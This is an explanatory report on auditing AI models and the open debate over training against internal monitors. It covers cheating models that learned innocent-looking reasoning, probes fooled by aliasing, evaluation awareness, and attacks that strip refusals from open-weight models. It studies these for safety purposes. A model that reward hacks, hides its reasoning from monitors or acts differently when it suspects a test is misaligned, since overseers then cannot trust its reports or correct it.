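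An explanation can match most of a system's decisions and still hide its bias. For example, a bank's system might approve 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A list of rules meant to explain the system could match 95% of its decisions and differ on 50 of the 1,000 applicants. If the rules approve 50 women whom the system rejected, they approve 250 women in total and show a gap of only 10 points. With 90% agreement, they could approve 100 of the rejected women and show no gap. The bank could then truthfully report that its explanation is 90% accurate, though all the errors would be about women whom the system rejected.

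*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a different weakness. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that explain a decision by making many small changes to the input and recording how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real cases, so the team built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex on realistic inputs but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The explanations then tended to point to the harmless rule, even though the classifiers discriminated when judging real applicants.

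Both results concern small classifiers working on tables of data, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But a developer auditing a language model has the same freedom to choose, and probably more of it. They can decide which transcripts to examine, which tool to use, which features to display and how strongly to steer. SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, much as the bank's rules leave out some applicants.

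A developer can hide a real problem by running many analyses of a model and showing only one that looks clean. Suppose each of ten independent analyses has a 70% chance of finding the problem. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An auditor who committed to one analysis in advance would be misled only 30% of the time. Real analyses of the same model overlap, so the developer's advantage would be smaller than this, but still large.

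Anthropic's work on grader awareness in Mythos 5 shows how an audit could realistically give a false clean result. Two methods found grader awareness, but an SAE measurement failed to. If the company had published only the SAE result, every statement in the system card could have been true, and readers would have wrongly concluded that the model had no grader awareness.

A successful steering demonstration doesn't rule out a flattering account either, since Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places could work about as well as edits at the supposedly important ones. An auditor can guard against cherry-picking by fixing the method before seeing any results and asking for a list of every analysis the developer ran. The auditor should also choose some of the test cases, including ones where a simplified account is most likely to be wrong. A sound explanation should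 predict what the model will do in those cases.

### A probe that measures the wrong thing

Sometimes a tool fails in a way that makes the model look as if it had deceived it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a simple game. The model learns a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. It is supposed to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret bit | True answer | Prescribed answer |
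|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a lie detector might train a probe for the truth on conversations in which the model is honest, because those are the easiest to collect. In this game, those are the conversations with allies. But the last two columns are identical in those rows, so the researcher can't tell from the training data whether the probe has learned to read the true answer or the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

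The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen case where the bit is 1 than to one where it is 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe always ranks the cases backwards. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for a single probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true answer

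Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. Near the output, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and therefore, by the equation above, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, read the true bit from the same activations with a score of 1.000. Someone who saw only the first probe's score for the truth could easily conclude that the model had learned to conceal what it knew.

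The mistake can also produce a false clean result. A monitor might be set to raise an alarm when the probe's reading of the truth differs from the model's output. If the secret bit is 1 and the model falsely reports 0 to a rival, the monitor should raise an alarm. But if the probe is in fact reading the prescribed answer, its reading is also 0, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Testing the probe on additional honest conversations wouldn't reveal the fault. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one version, Jayabahu compared a probe newly trained for that wording with an older probe carried over from a reference version. Both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986. Across all 14 wordings, newly trained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000,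 while the older probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. An auditor who retrains a probe for every model version could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

Two of the probes trained on honest conversations still worked, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. Both came from models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. These models appeared to deceive rivals about half the time only because a fixed answer is false about half the time. Jayabahu recommends reporting error rates separately for each true answer, which would reveal this pattern.

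The remedy is also less complete than the perfect scores suggest. The improved probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the gain. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the bit, probes could often still find it, but none of the tested models deceived rivals reliably.

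An auditor can check what a reading means by including cases in which its possible meanings disagree. For a truth probe, this requires some labelled examples of the model lying. That is a serious difficulty when nobody has yet caught the model in a lie, and Jayabahu offers no way round it. The auditor can still avoid treating a low score as proof that the model has hidden or lost the truth. A low score can also result from a badly designed probe or from training the model against its own monitor, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

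### Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested

A system with evaluation awareness may behave well because the input looks like a test, which is the problem Slack and colleagues built into their classifiers. Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Mythos 5 as significant, and notes that the model didn't always put either into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found unspoken evaluation awareness during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and confirmed their findings with other methods.

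An auditor can steer the model away from the suspicion that it is being tested and see how it behaves. This looks like tampering, because the auditor removes an internal warning sign and then reports on the model's behaviour. Someone could use the same steering to lower the measured awareness and make an audit look more trustworthy. Whether the steering is a legitimate test or tampering depends on what the tester does with the result.

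In Anthropic's June experiment, steering the model to be less aware of graders made it draw less attention to its own good conduct. This suggests that the unsteered model had been presenting itself a little better because it expected a grader. The result is mildly unflattering, which makes the experiment more credible as a test. But the steering was weak and may have left much of the awareness in place, so the lack of an egregious rise in misbehaviour is only limited reassurance.

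The effect of incomplete suppression can be large. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and r₀ its rate in the others. The audit then observes

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If the model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the rest, the observed rate is 2%. If steering halves the share it recognises to 40%, the observed rate rises to 4%, still well below the true 6%. The auditor could extrapolate from these two measurements to the rate when the model recognises no tests and recover the 6%, provided that steering changed only how often the model recognises tests. This is the kind of estimate that cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card.

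That condition is hard to meet. A steering vector for test awareness may overlap with the direction for danger, and removing both could make a model misbehave because it no longer recognises a request as harmful, so the audit would exaggerate the problem. Strong steering can also impair a model so much that it can't carry out a complicated deception, which would make it look safer than it is. Using a control vector and checking that the steered model can still do difficult tasks both help to separate these effects from the intended one.

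The auditor also needs a separate way to measure awareness. Steering along a vector always changes the reading along it, so a lower reading on the same probe is not evidence that the model has stopped suspecting a test. An NLA description or a probe built from different examples would be better, though either could share the first probe's mistakes.

A more demanding check would test the method on a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it. If suppressing the model's awareness of being tested doesn't bring out the bad behaviour, a clean result from the same method on a commercial model means very little. If it does, the auditor still has to publish the steered and unsteered results together. A developer who reported only the better-looking result would give a flattering picture of the model, even if the experiment was sound.

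## What happens when a model is trained against its own monitor

Nobody has to tamper with a monitor to spoil it. A developer with a working lie detector may be tempted to penalise the model in training whenever the detector fires, in the hope of making it honest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls this kind of plan "the dumbest possible strategy" for getting practical use out of interpretability. The formula for the reward shows why:

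reward = task score − λ × alarm

Here the alarm is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The formula has no term for whether the model is honest. The model can score better by no longer lying or by lying without setting off the alarm, and training reinforces whichever works. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

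An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gives an idea of when hiding pays. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained it on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving anything. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and an alarm cost 3. If a monitor caught 90% of cheats, cheating was worth on average

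3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

An honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, given a success rate of roughly 35% and a false alarm in one attempt out of ten. This was more than cheating earned, but cheating would again earn more if the model found a way to cheat that the monitor caught less than 75% of the time.

The 90% monitor was a simulation that made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit, whereas real monitors make systematic mistakes. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally accurate or better before training, and the model still ended up cheating in most runs with a real monitor. A monitor's score on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

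### The argument for never doing it

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that developers should never train a model against its own monitor. Mowshowitz distinguishes the model's output X, the method M it uses to produce X, and the technique T that people use to inspect M. T could be a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a second model that reads the chain of thought. He argues that developers may train on X, but never on M or T.

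A trustworthy model and one that only seems trustworthy can give the same answers, so developers need tools that examine more than the answers to tell them apart. Few people in the debate deny this, but they disagree about how good the current tools are.

Under the reward formula, a penalty based on T favours concealment as well as good behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes this line with approval.

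Whether a model will learn concealment is an empirical question. Zvi expects that it will, given enough training. He thinks concealment is harder for a model to learn than good behaviour, so a little training against the monitor tends to improve the model, and a lot more teaches it to fool the monitor.

Finally, the developer won't notice the problem, because they relied on T to detect it. T's alarm rate falls in the same way whether the model has improved or has learned to hide.

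This is a strong argument for caution, but to justify "never", Zvi also has to assume that every way of training on T ends in concealment and that no other tool would reveal it. Most of the later dispute is about these assumptions.

### OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning

Zvi was responding to an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The researchers trained a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks and found that it often cheated, for example by writing code that returned whatever the tests expected without doing the work. Its chain of thought tended to reveal the cheating, and a second model given the chain of thought detected far more of it than one given only its actions.

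The team then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. According to Zvi's account, this at first produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. As training went on, the agent began to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. In a simpler task, where the researchers could recognise every cheat themselves, the penalised agent cheated less than the unpenalised one but still fairly often, and its remaining cheats didn't trigger the monitor. A developer without that independent check would have seen only the falling alarm rate. Using the monitor to reject answers instead of penalising them helped little. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

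This is good evidence that concealment can arise in a frontier model, without anyone asking for it, when cheating is rewarded. It is less clear how far this extends to other monitors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of both sides, relays Josh Levy's objection that the monitor in the training experiments couldn't see the agent's actions. The researchers chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning alone, but it meant the agent only had to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning and could still cheat openly in its actions. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem might have been easier than hiding everything.

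The OpenAI study also concerned written reasoning, which a model can change while acting exactly as before. Activations are part of the computation that produces the action, so it may be harder to change what a probe detects without changing anything else. Zvi applies the lesson to all interpretability tools, but the study didn't test whether it applies that broadly.

### Training pressure that nobody intended

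Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training a model against a monitor that sees only its outputs can still make its written reasoning misleading. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too.

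Developers also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains how a standard check could miss the damage. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model revealed a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those episodes and lost reward each time. Those cases, only about 15 in every million training episodes, could teach the model to stop mentioning such goals.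 Its reasoning would otherwise stay the same, so an average score for how easy it is to monitor wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

A developer who never puts a monitor's output into the reward can still exert some training pressure through it. If engineers repair only the flaws in training tasks that the monitor reveals, the flaws it misses remain and continue to reward bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility about their own work, though they had found no sign of it. Anthropic has likewise fixed training problems that its probes revealed. Since some pressure is hard to avoid, developers need to know how much a given tool can withstand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train a model's written reasoning to "look nice".

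### Goodfire's case for training on internals

Some researchers think that the forbidden technique, training a model against its own monitor, may be necessary. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) points out that current methods all define what a good output looks like. If a model can produce good outputs for bad reasons, judging outputs more accurately won't fix the problem, and the training signal will have to come from inside the model. The author agrees that training written reasoning to look nice is "very stupid".

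Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has the most developed programme of this kind. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) starts from the observation that a model learns everything its training data implies, whether or not the developer wants it to. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak will get better at maths and also start talking like a pirate. With an SAE, a developer can see roughly which features a given example would strengthen. Goodfire wants to use this information to train the model on the maths without also teaching it the pirate-speak.

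The obvious way to keep a model from learning pirate-speak is to delete the pirate direction from every update to the weights. Goodfire reports that this fails because pirate-speak still improves the training score. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve that score, leads the model to represent pirate-speak another way. The company therefore tries to change what the model is under pressure to learn, instead of blocking one way of learning it. One of its inspirations is the preventative steering described earlier, which supplies an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.

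Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucination. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, using several probes. The probes had been trained on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked factual claims by searching the web. One pair of probes picked out factual claims in a long answer and estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Another pair scored its retractions and corrections, and the reward combined these scores with checks that the text was readable and on topic.

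The important design choice was where the scoring probes got their activations. Suppose y is the text that the model writes. A probe would ordinarily read the activations of the model in training, which has weights θ that keep changing. Goodfire had the original model, with fixed weights θ₀, process the same text and ran the probe on that:

ordinary score = probe(h(y, θ)), Goodfire's score = probe(h(y, θ₀))

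Ordinarily, a change in θ can raise the score even if the text stays the same, but with the frozen copy, the score depends only on the text. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but people can read and judge that text.

The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when it ran together with the probes and chose the best of 32 attempted repairs. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting repairs while the model was still writing, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the original model's hallucinations fell by about 31%. Much of the 58% reduction is therefore due to the monitoring system rather than to training on the probes.

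Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 in computing, while having Gemini check the same material would have cost an estimated $344,000. The model made fewer errors while making almost as many factual claims per answer as before, averaging 63.4 compared with 63.6. Its scores on standard tests mostly stayed level, though it dropped two points on one broad test of knowledge.

The probes also kept working after training. The probes that had supplied the reward chose good repairs about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, though the team checked this on only one run. When the probes for false claims ran on the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of the hallucinations.

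This is a counterexample to the claim that training on a probe always ruins it, but the test was fairly easy. The probes that detect false claims never supplied the reward, so it is less surprising that they kept working. Gemini also provided both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so any blind spot in its fact-checking would affect both. Most importantly, nothing in the experiment rewarded the model for hallucinating, whereas in OpenAI's study cheating earned points that counteracted the penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by Kaufmann and colleagues that supports this distinction. They found that training on written reasoning made it harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output, but not when the two were independent or aligned. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change their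 result.

### Which probe, and for what purpose

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this line of research in February 2026 without endorsing its use in frontier models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his main argument. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. By convention, developers may train on outputs but not on written reasoning, and hardly anyone trains on internals. Nanda sees no reason in principle why internals should be off limits. Whether training on them does harm depends on facts researchers haven't yet established.

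Nanda also suggests why some uses should be safer than others. Gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task by behaving properly, the safeguard only has to be harder to defeat than proper behavior is to learn. But if defeating the safeguard is the only way to do well, it has to withstand everything that training can find. The risk also depends on the purpose. He would worry about training on internals to prevent reward hacking, because this might damage auditors' ability to detect deception in general, but much less about using internals to make a model write tidier code.

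His other distinction is between a fixed probe and one that the developer regularly retrains. If a model escapes a fixed probe, a new probe may still find the concept in its new place. With a probe that keeps following the model, training might continue until no probe of that kind can find the concept at all. Nanda therefore considers retraining the greater danger, though he expects it to change behaviour more effectively. Together with Goodfire's method, this gives three set-ups that are easy to confuse:

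| Set-up | How the alarm could fall without better behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fixed probe on a frozen copy of the model | The model writes text that misleads the copy |
| Fixed probe on the model in training | The activations shift away from what the probe recognises |
| Regularly updated probe on the model in training | The concept becomes unreadable to probes of that kind |

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen compared training against fixed probes with training against probes that were updated throughout. With fixed probes, the models soon satisfied the probe completely, but their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on Qwen3 14B, training against updated probes for dishonesty raised the model's score on a test of honesty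 under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with no loss of general ability.

The team then trained new probes from scratch on the finished models. The dishonesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model. The harmfulness probes had 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. So the retraining that worried Nanda changed the models' behaviour, as he had expected, but new probes could still detect both concepts.

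That is encouraging, with some reservations. The team tested the new probes mainly on prepared examples like those used to train them, so the scores show that the finished model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text. They are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the lies the model itself still tells. The models also became less harmful, but they hardly ever refused requests. One, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often wrote garbled text. The probes could penalise harm but couldn't specify what a good answer would be. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

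The share of lies a detector catches also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a study by the research group FAR.AI in which models trained with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies went on to lie more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or if training kept the model close to an honest starting point. This fits the programming experiment, where cheating no longer increased the model's expected reward once the monitor caught enough of it.

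The outcome also depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them, the model's activations no longer drifted away from the patterns the probe could detect. Some cheating continued, in forms that the probe had never been good at catching. The team applied this and other improvements, such as easier problems and a more sensitive alarm, to a medical chat task in which the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses. Agreement with mistakes fell to the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. In a biography-writing task, the same approach reduced made-up facts by only 9 percentage points with a probe, but by 86 with a stronger AI judge.

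### Burden of proof and commercial pressure

Nanda warned his critics against an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard they apply only to internals. Bronson Schoen replied, in a comment reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that internals are a special case. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. A developer who trains on the internals has nothing further to check, and if the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the training may only have hidden it.

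Nanda answered that there is more than one way to monitor a model's internals. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and losing the ability to detect one concept needn't affect detection of the others. This is a good reply to the claim that everything would break at once, and the experiment with updated probes gives it some support. But a developer can't use it to predict which tools will still work after a particular training run.

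Schoen also complained that laboratories assume a useful method causes no concealment until somebody shows that it does, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. He expects companies to adopt a method that seems to cure reward hacking, even if they have no detector that they know the method hasn't affected. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate concealment if it occurred, but he adds that they would also need to show that the broken tool had been worth keeping. In his opinion, detecting misuse by users was the only important job for which model internals had yet proved useful.

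Schoen has the stronger argument here. Outsiders can test a published method on open models, but not the version a company runs on its own unreleased model. The accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that companies don't always know what they are training on.

The dispute is sharper because some critics suspect that Goodfire will sell these methods to frontier laboratories. They can't see how else it would earn the profits its investors expect. Nanda doubted that this was the company's main plan and thought that laboratories wouldn't make such troublesome changes to their training systems without a large gain. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the changes would take a few days. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed it reproducing the hallucination method. *The most forbidden technique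 is not always forbidden* (2026) reports the announcement and the outcry over it. Goodfire can now sell the method, though Silico's customers may well be companies that adapt open models rather than frontier laboratories.

The same post argues that making one monitor unreliable by training against it can be a reasonable trade-off as long as others remain, and that the real danger is training against every reliable method at once. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes stricter conditions. A developer should do no capability training during or after training on internals, should evaluate the version from before the training on internals, and should release both versions. These conditions would at least give outsiders a model whose monitors nobody had trained against, but they would hinder a company that wants to keep improving its model.

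### Keeping a detector out of training

A held-out detector is a monitor that the developer keeps out of training so that it remains an independent check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* presents a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows the benefit of doing this. Suppose a laboratory has a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the laboratory trains against a test that is easy to get around, every model learns to pass, so a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

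Now suppose that the laboratory keeps the test out of training, throws away any model that fails, and tries another method. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability

9 / (9 + 9) = 50%

A second held-out test of the same quality would raise this to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. The calculation also assumes each new attempt is a fresh draw from the list. If engineers keep adjusting one method until its model passes, they are slowly training against the test themselves.

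Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and for the final test. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and SAEs, because they have to run on a vast amount of text. The final test happens only once per model, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. The company admits that this is still hypothetical. It also points out that today's most successful tools rest on much the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training made a model violate that assumption, both sets of tools could fail together.

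Some evidence suggests that monitors that read only a model's outputs can fail together. In three of their training runs, Wong and colleagues tested the cheating model against three AI judges that were not used in its training. The judge used in training had lost 43% of its accuracy, and the held-out judges lost between 30% and 34%. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and the researchers say that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. Many people would have accepted the held-out judges as independent because they were different models from different companies, but all four judges had the same task and instructions, so they probably had similar blind spots.

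A developer who wants an independent check should therefore measure how often two detectors miss the same cases, both before and after training. It would help to use detectors that examine different things, such as one that reads activations and another that checks whether the finished code works. In OpenAI's simpler task, the researchers knew about the hidden cheating only because they checked whether the code worked.

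Byrnes describes a more speculative way to protect a monitor. He accepts that training a language model directly on an interpretability signal is almost certainly a bad idea, but he thinks the human brain does something similar without the expected harm. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read beliefs. In his account, the resulting reward changes what a person wants, while a separate process driven by accuracy updates what the person believes. The reward therefore puts no direct pressure on the person to distort the beliefs that the reward system reads. Current language models have no such separation. Byrnes concedes that problems can also arise indirectly, because a person or machine that stumbles on a way to avoid the signal will tend to repeat it.

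### Whether a model could do this unprompted

Experiments have produced models whose internal monitors miss what they were built to catch, but this has generally required training or instructions. Whether a model could learn about a monitor from its surroundings and evade it without either is a separate question.

Many researchers expect that a model could learn to hide its plans from its written reasoning even if that reasoning is never trained against a monitor. In reactions that Zvi collected, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned against treating a ban on training the chain of thought as a complete solution, since a clever enough deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception there. Nora Ammann similarly said that a model might work out from context that it is in training and begin to hide its plans without ever having been penalised for them. Zvi wouldn't rely on a safety plan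 that requires future models not to realise that people read their reasoning.

Deliberately evading a probe looks much harder for a model than leaving something out of its written reasoning, which only requires writing different words. The model would have to influence its own activations in the right way while still carrying out the behaviour it wanted to hide, and it would get no feedback on whether it had succeeded. When a model is trained against the probe, the reward provides that feedback millions of times, and the model doesn't need to know that the probe exists.

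Research on introspection suggests that models have a little of the ability they would need to control what a monitor reads from their activations. In experiments that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in 2025, researchers inserted a concept into a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The most capable models sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept, but they usually failed. When told to think about something, models could also strengthen their internal representation of it to some extent. Later work has generally described such abilities as real but narrow and unreliable. These abilities fall far short of controlling what a particular probe will read, though they could improve as models do.

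Some of the evidence from audits is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's internal tools detected suspicions of being tested that Mythos 5 never wrote down, so a model can leave a thought out of its text without hiding it from every internal monitor. But this is weak evidence about a model that is trying to hide its thoughts, and an audit can't count the cases its tools missed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested a more direct experiment for written reasoning. Researchers would avoid training on the reasoning, tell the model that it is being monitored, and see whether it can misbehave without being detected. They could run the same test with a probe, comparing models that know about the probe with models that don't.

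## Technical safeguards against tampering

A developer can keep a detector out of its own training runs, but it can't control what other people do with weights they have downloaded. Researchers have proposed several safeguards for downloaded weights and a few against altered auditing tools. These safeguards protect different things, so the success of one is weak evidence that another will work. For example, a model could refuse every harmful request and still place a company in the wrong city because someone edited that fact.

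| Safeguard | What it protects | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | The model's refusals | The developer, before release |
| Filtering the training data | The model's ignorance of dangerous material | The developer, before the main training |
| Detecting and reversing edits | What the model says about facts | Whoever receives the file |
| Signatures and records of origin | The identity of the file | The publisher, and every user who checks |
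| Testing a model with the tool attached | The auditing tool | The auditor |

### Training refusals to survive an attack

The usual starting point is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ordinary safety training adjusts a model's weights θ until the model refuses harmful requests. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts θ so that the model still refuses after them. In simplified form, it minimises

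average of harm(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A + λ × damage(θ)

A(θ) is the weights after an attack, harm measures how far the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and damage measures lost ability on ordinary tasks. λ sets the balance between harm and damage.

SEAM, a later method, is meant to make a model worse at ordinary tasks if an attacker trains it towards harm. A training step of size η on harmful examples changes the weights by −ηg, where the gradient g lists how fast the error on those examples rises with each weight. If k is the gradient for ordinary tasks, the step changes the error on those tasks by roughly −η(g · k). SEAM trains the model so that g and k point in roughly opposite directions, which makes g · k negative, so the step increases the error on ordinary tasks. With g = (1, 0), k = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, that error rises by about 0.08.

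Both methods were built for an attacker who retrains the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known attacks that involve no training, the most effective of which removes the refusal direction. They measured how many harmful requests Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after this attack, on three standard sets of requests:

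| Training | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM's trap was never triggered, because the attacker took no training steps. TAR seems to have held up better, but how much better is unclear. The paper gives its HarmBench figure as 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what looks like the same test, and in a separate set of runs the attack succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests. The TAR model also scored only 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the model with ordinary training, so it may appear safer partly because it is less capable.

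The table slightly understates how well the defences work, because it counts a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With one variant, chosen beforehand using other requests, the SEAM model answered 58% of BeaverTails requests and 8% of HarmBench requests. With ten variants, which an attacker who has the weights can easily try, it answered 70% and 93%.

### Making refusal depend on more than one direction

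If refusal depends largely on one direction, an obvious remedy is to spread it over more of the model. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model toward this. At each training step, ART finds the refusal direction whose removal would do the most harm, removes it from a copy of the model, and adjusts the original so that harmful text stays unlikely even in the copy. This training can succeed only if something other than that direction keeps harmful text unlikely.

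ART gave only partial protection. In Gemma 3 1B, it cut the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 93% to 49% on BeaverTails, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 99% to 65%, while harmful fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time with or without ART. Combining ART with TAR gave the best balance, with attack success rates of 67% for removing the refusal direction and 43% for fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence will remain exploitable if it suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

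### A wider comparison

Researchers have tested most of these defences on different models, with different attacks and scoring methods, so their claims are nearly impossible to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. A grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

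For each pair of model and attack, the team searched over 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may be no use to anyone planning harm, even if it complies with harmful requests.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. They included five versions of Llama 3 8B released by the developers of various defences, among them a TAR model and a model trained, like ART, to resist removal of the refusal direction. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the requested answer format accounted for only 8 points of that loss. Two separate teams have found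 that TAR substantially reduces a model's ordinary ability, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

A defence called CRL, which changes how a model represents harmful material, did nothing against deliberate attacks (an average of 0.85 with or without it). It did reduce accidental damage: after harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35. This could be useful to people who adapt open models in good faith, who probably far outnumber attackers.

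The team also applied seven defences to three models and found similar results. Two of the seven cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet still left them at 0.70 or more under attack. Larger models don't seem to be harder to tamper with either. In a smaller test, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-weight counterparts.

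### Why known attacks make a weak test

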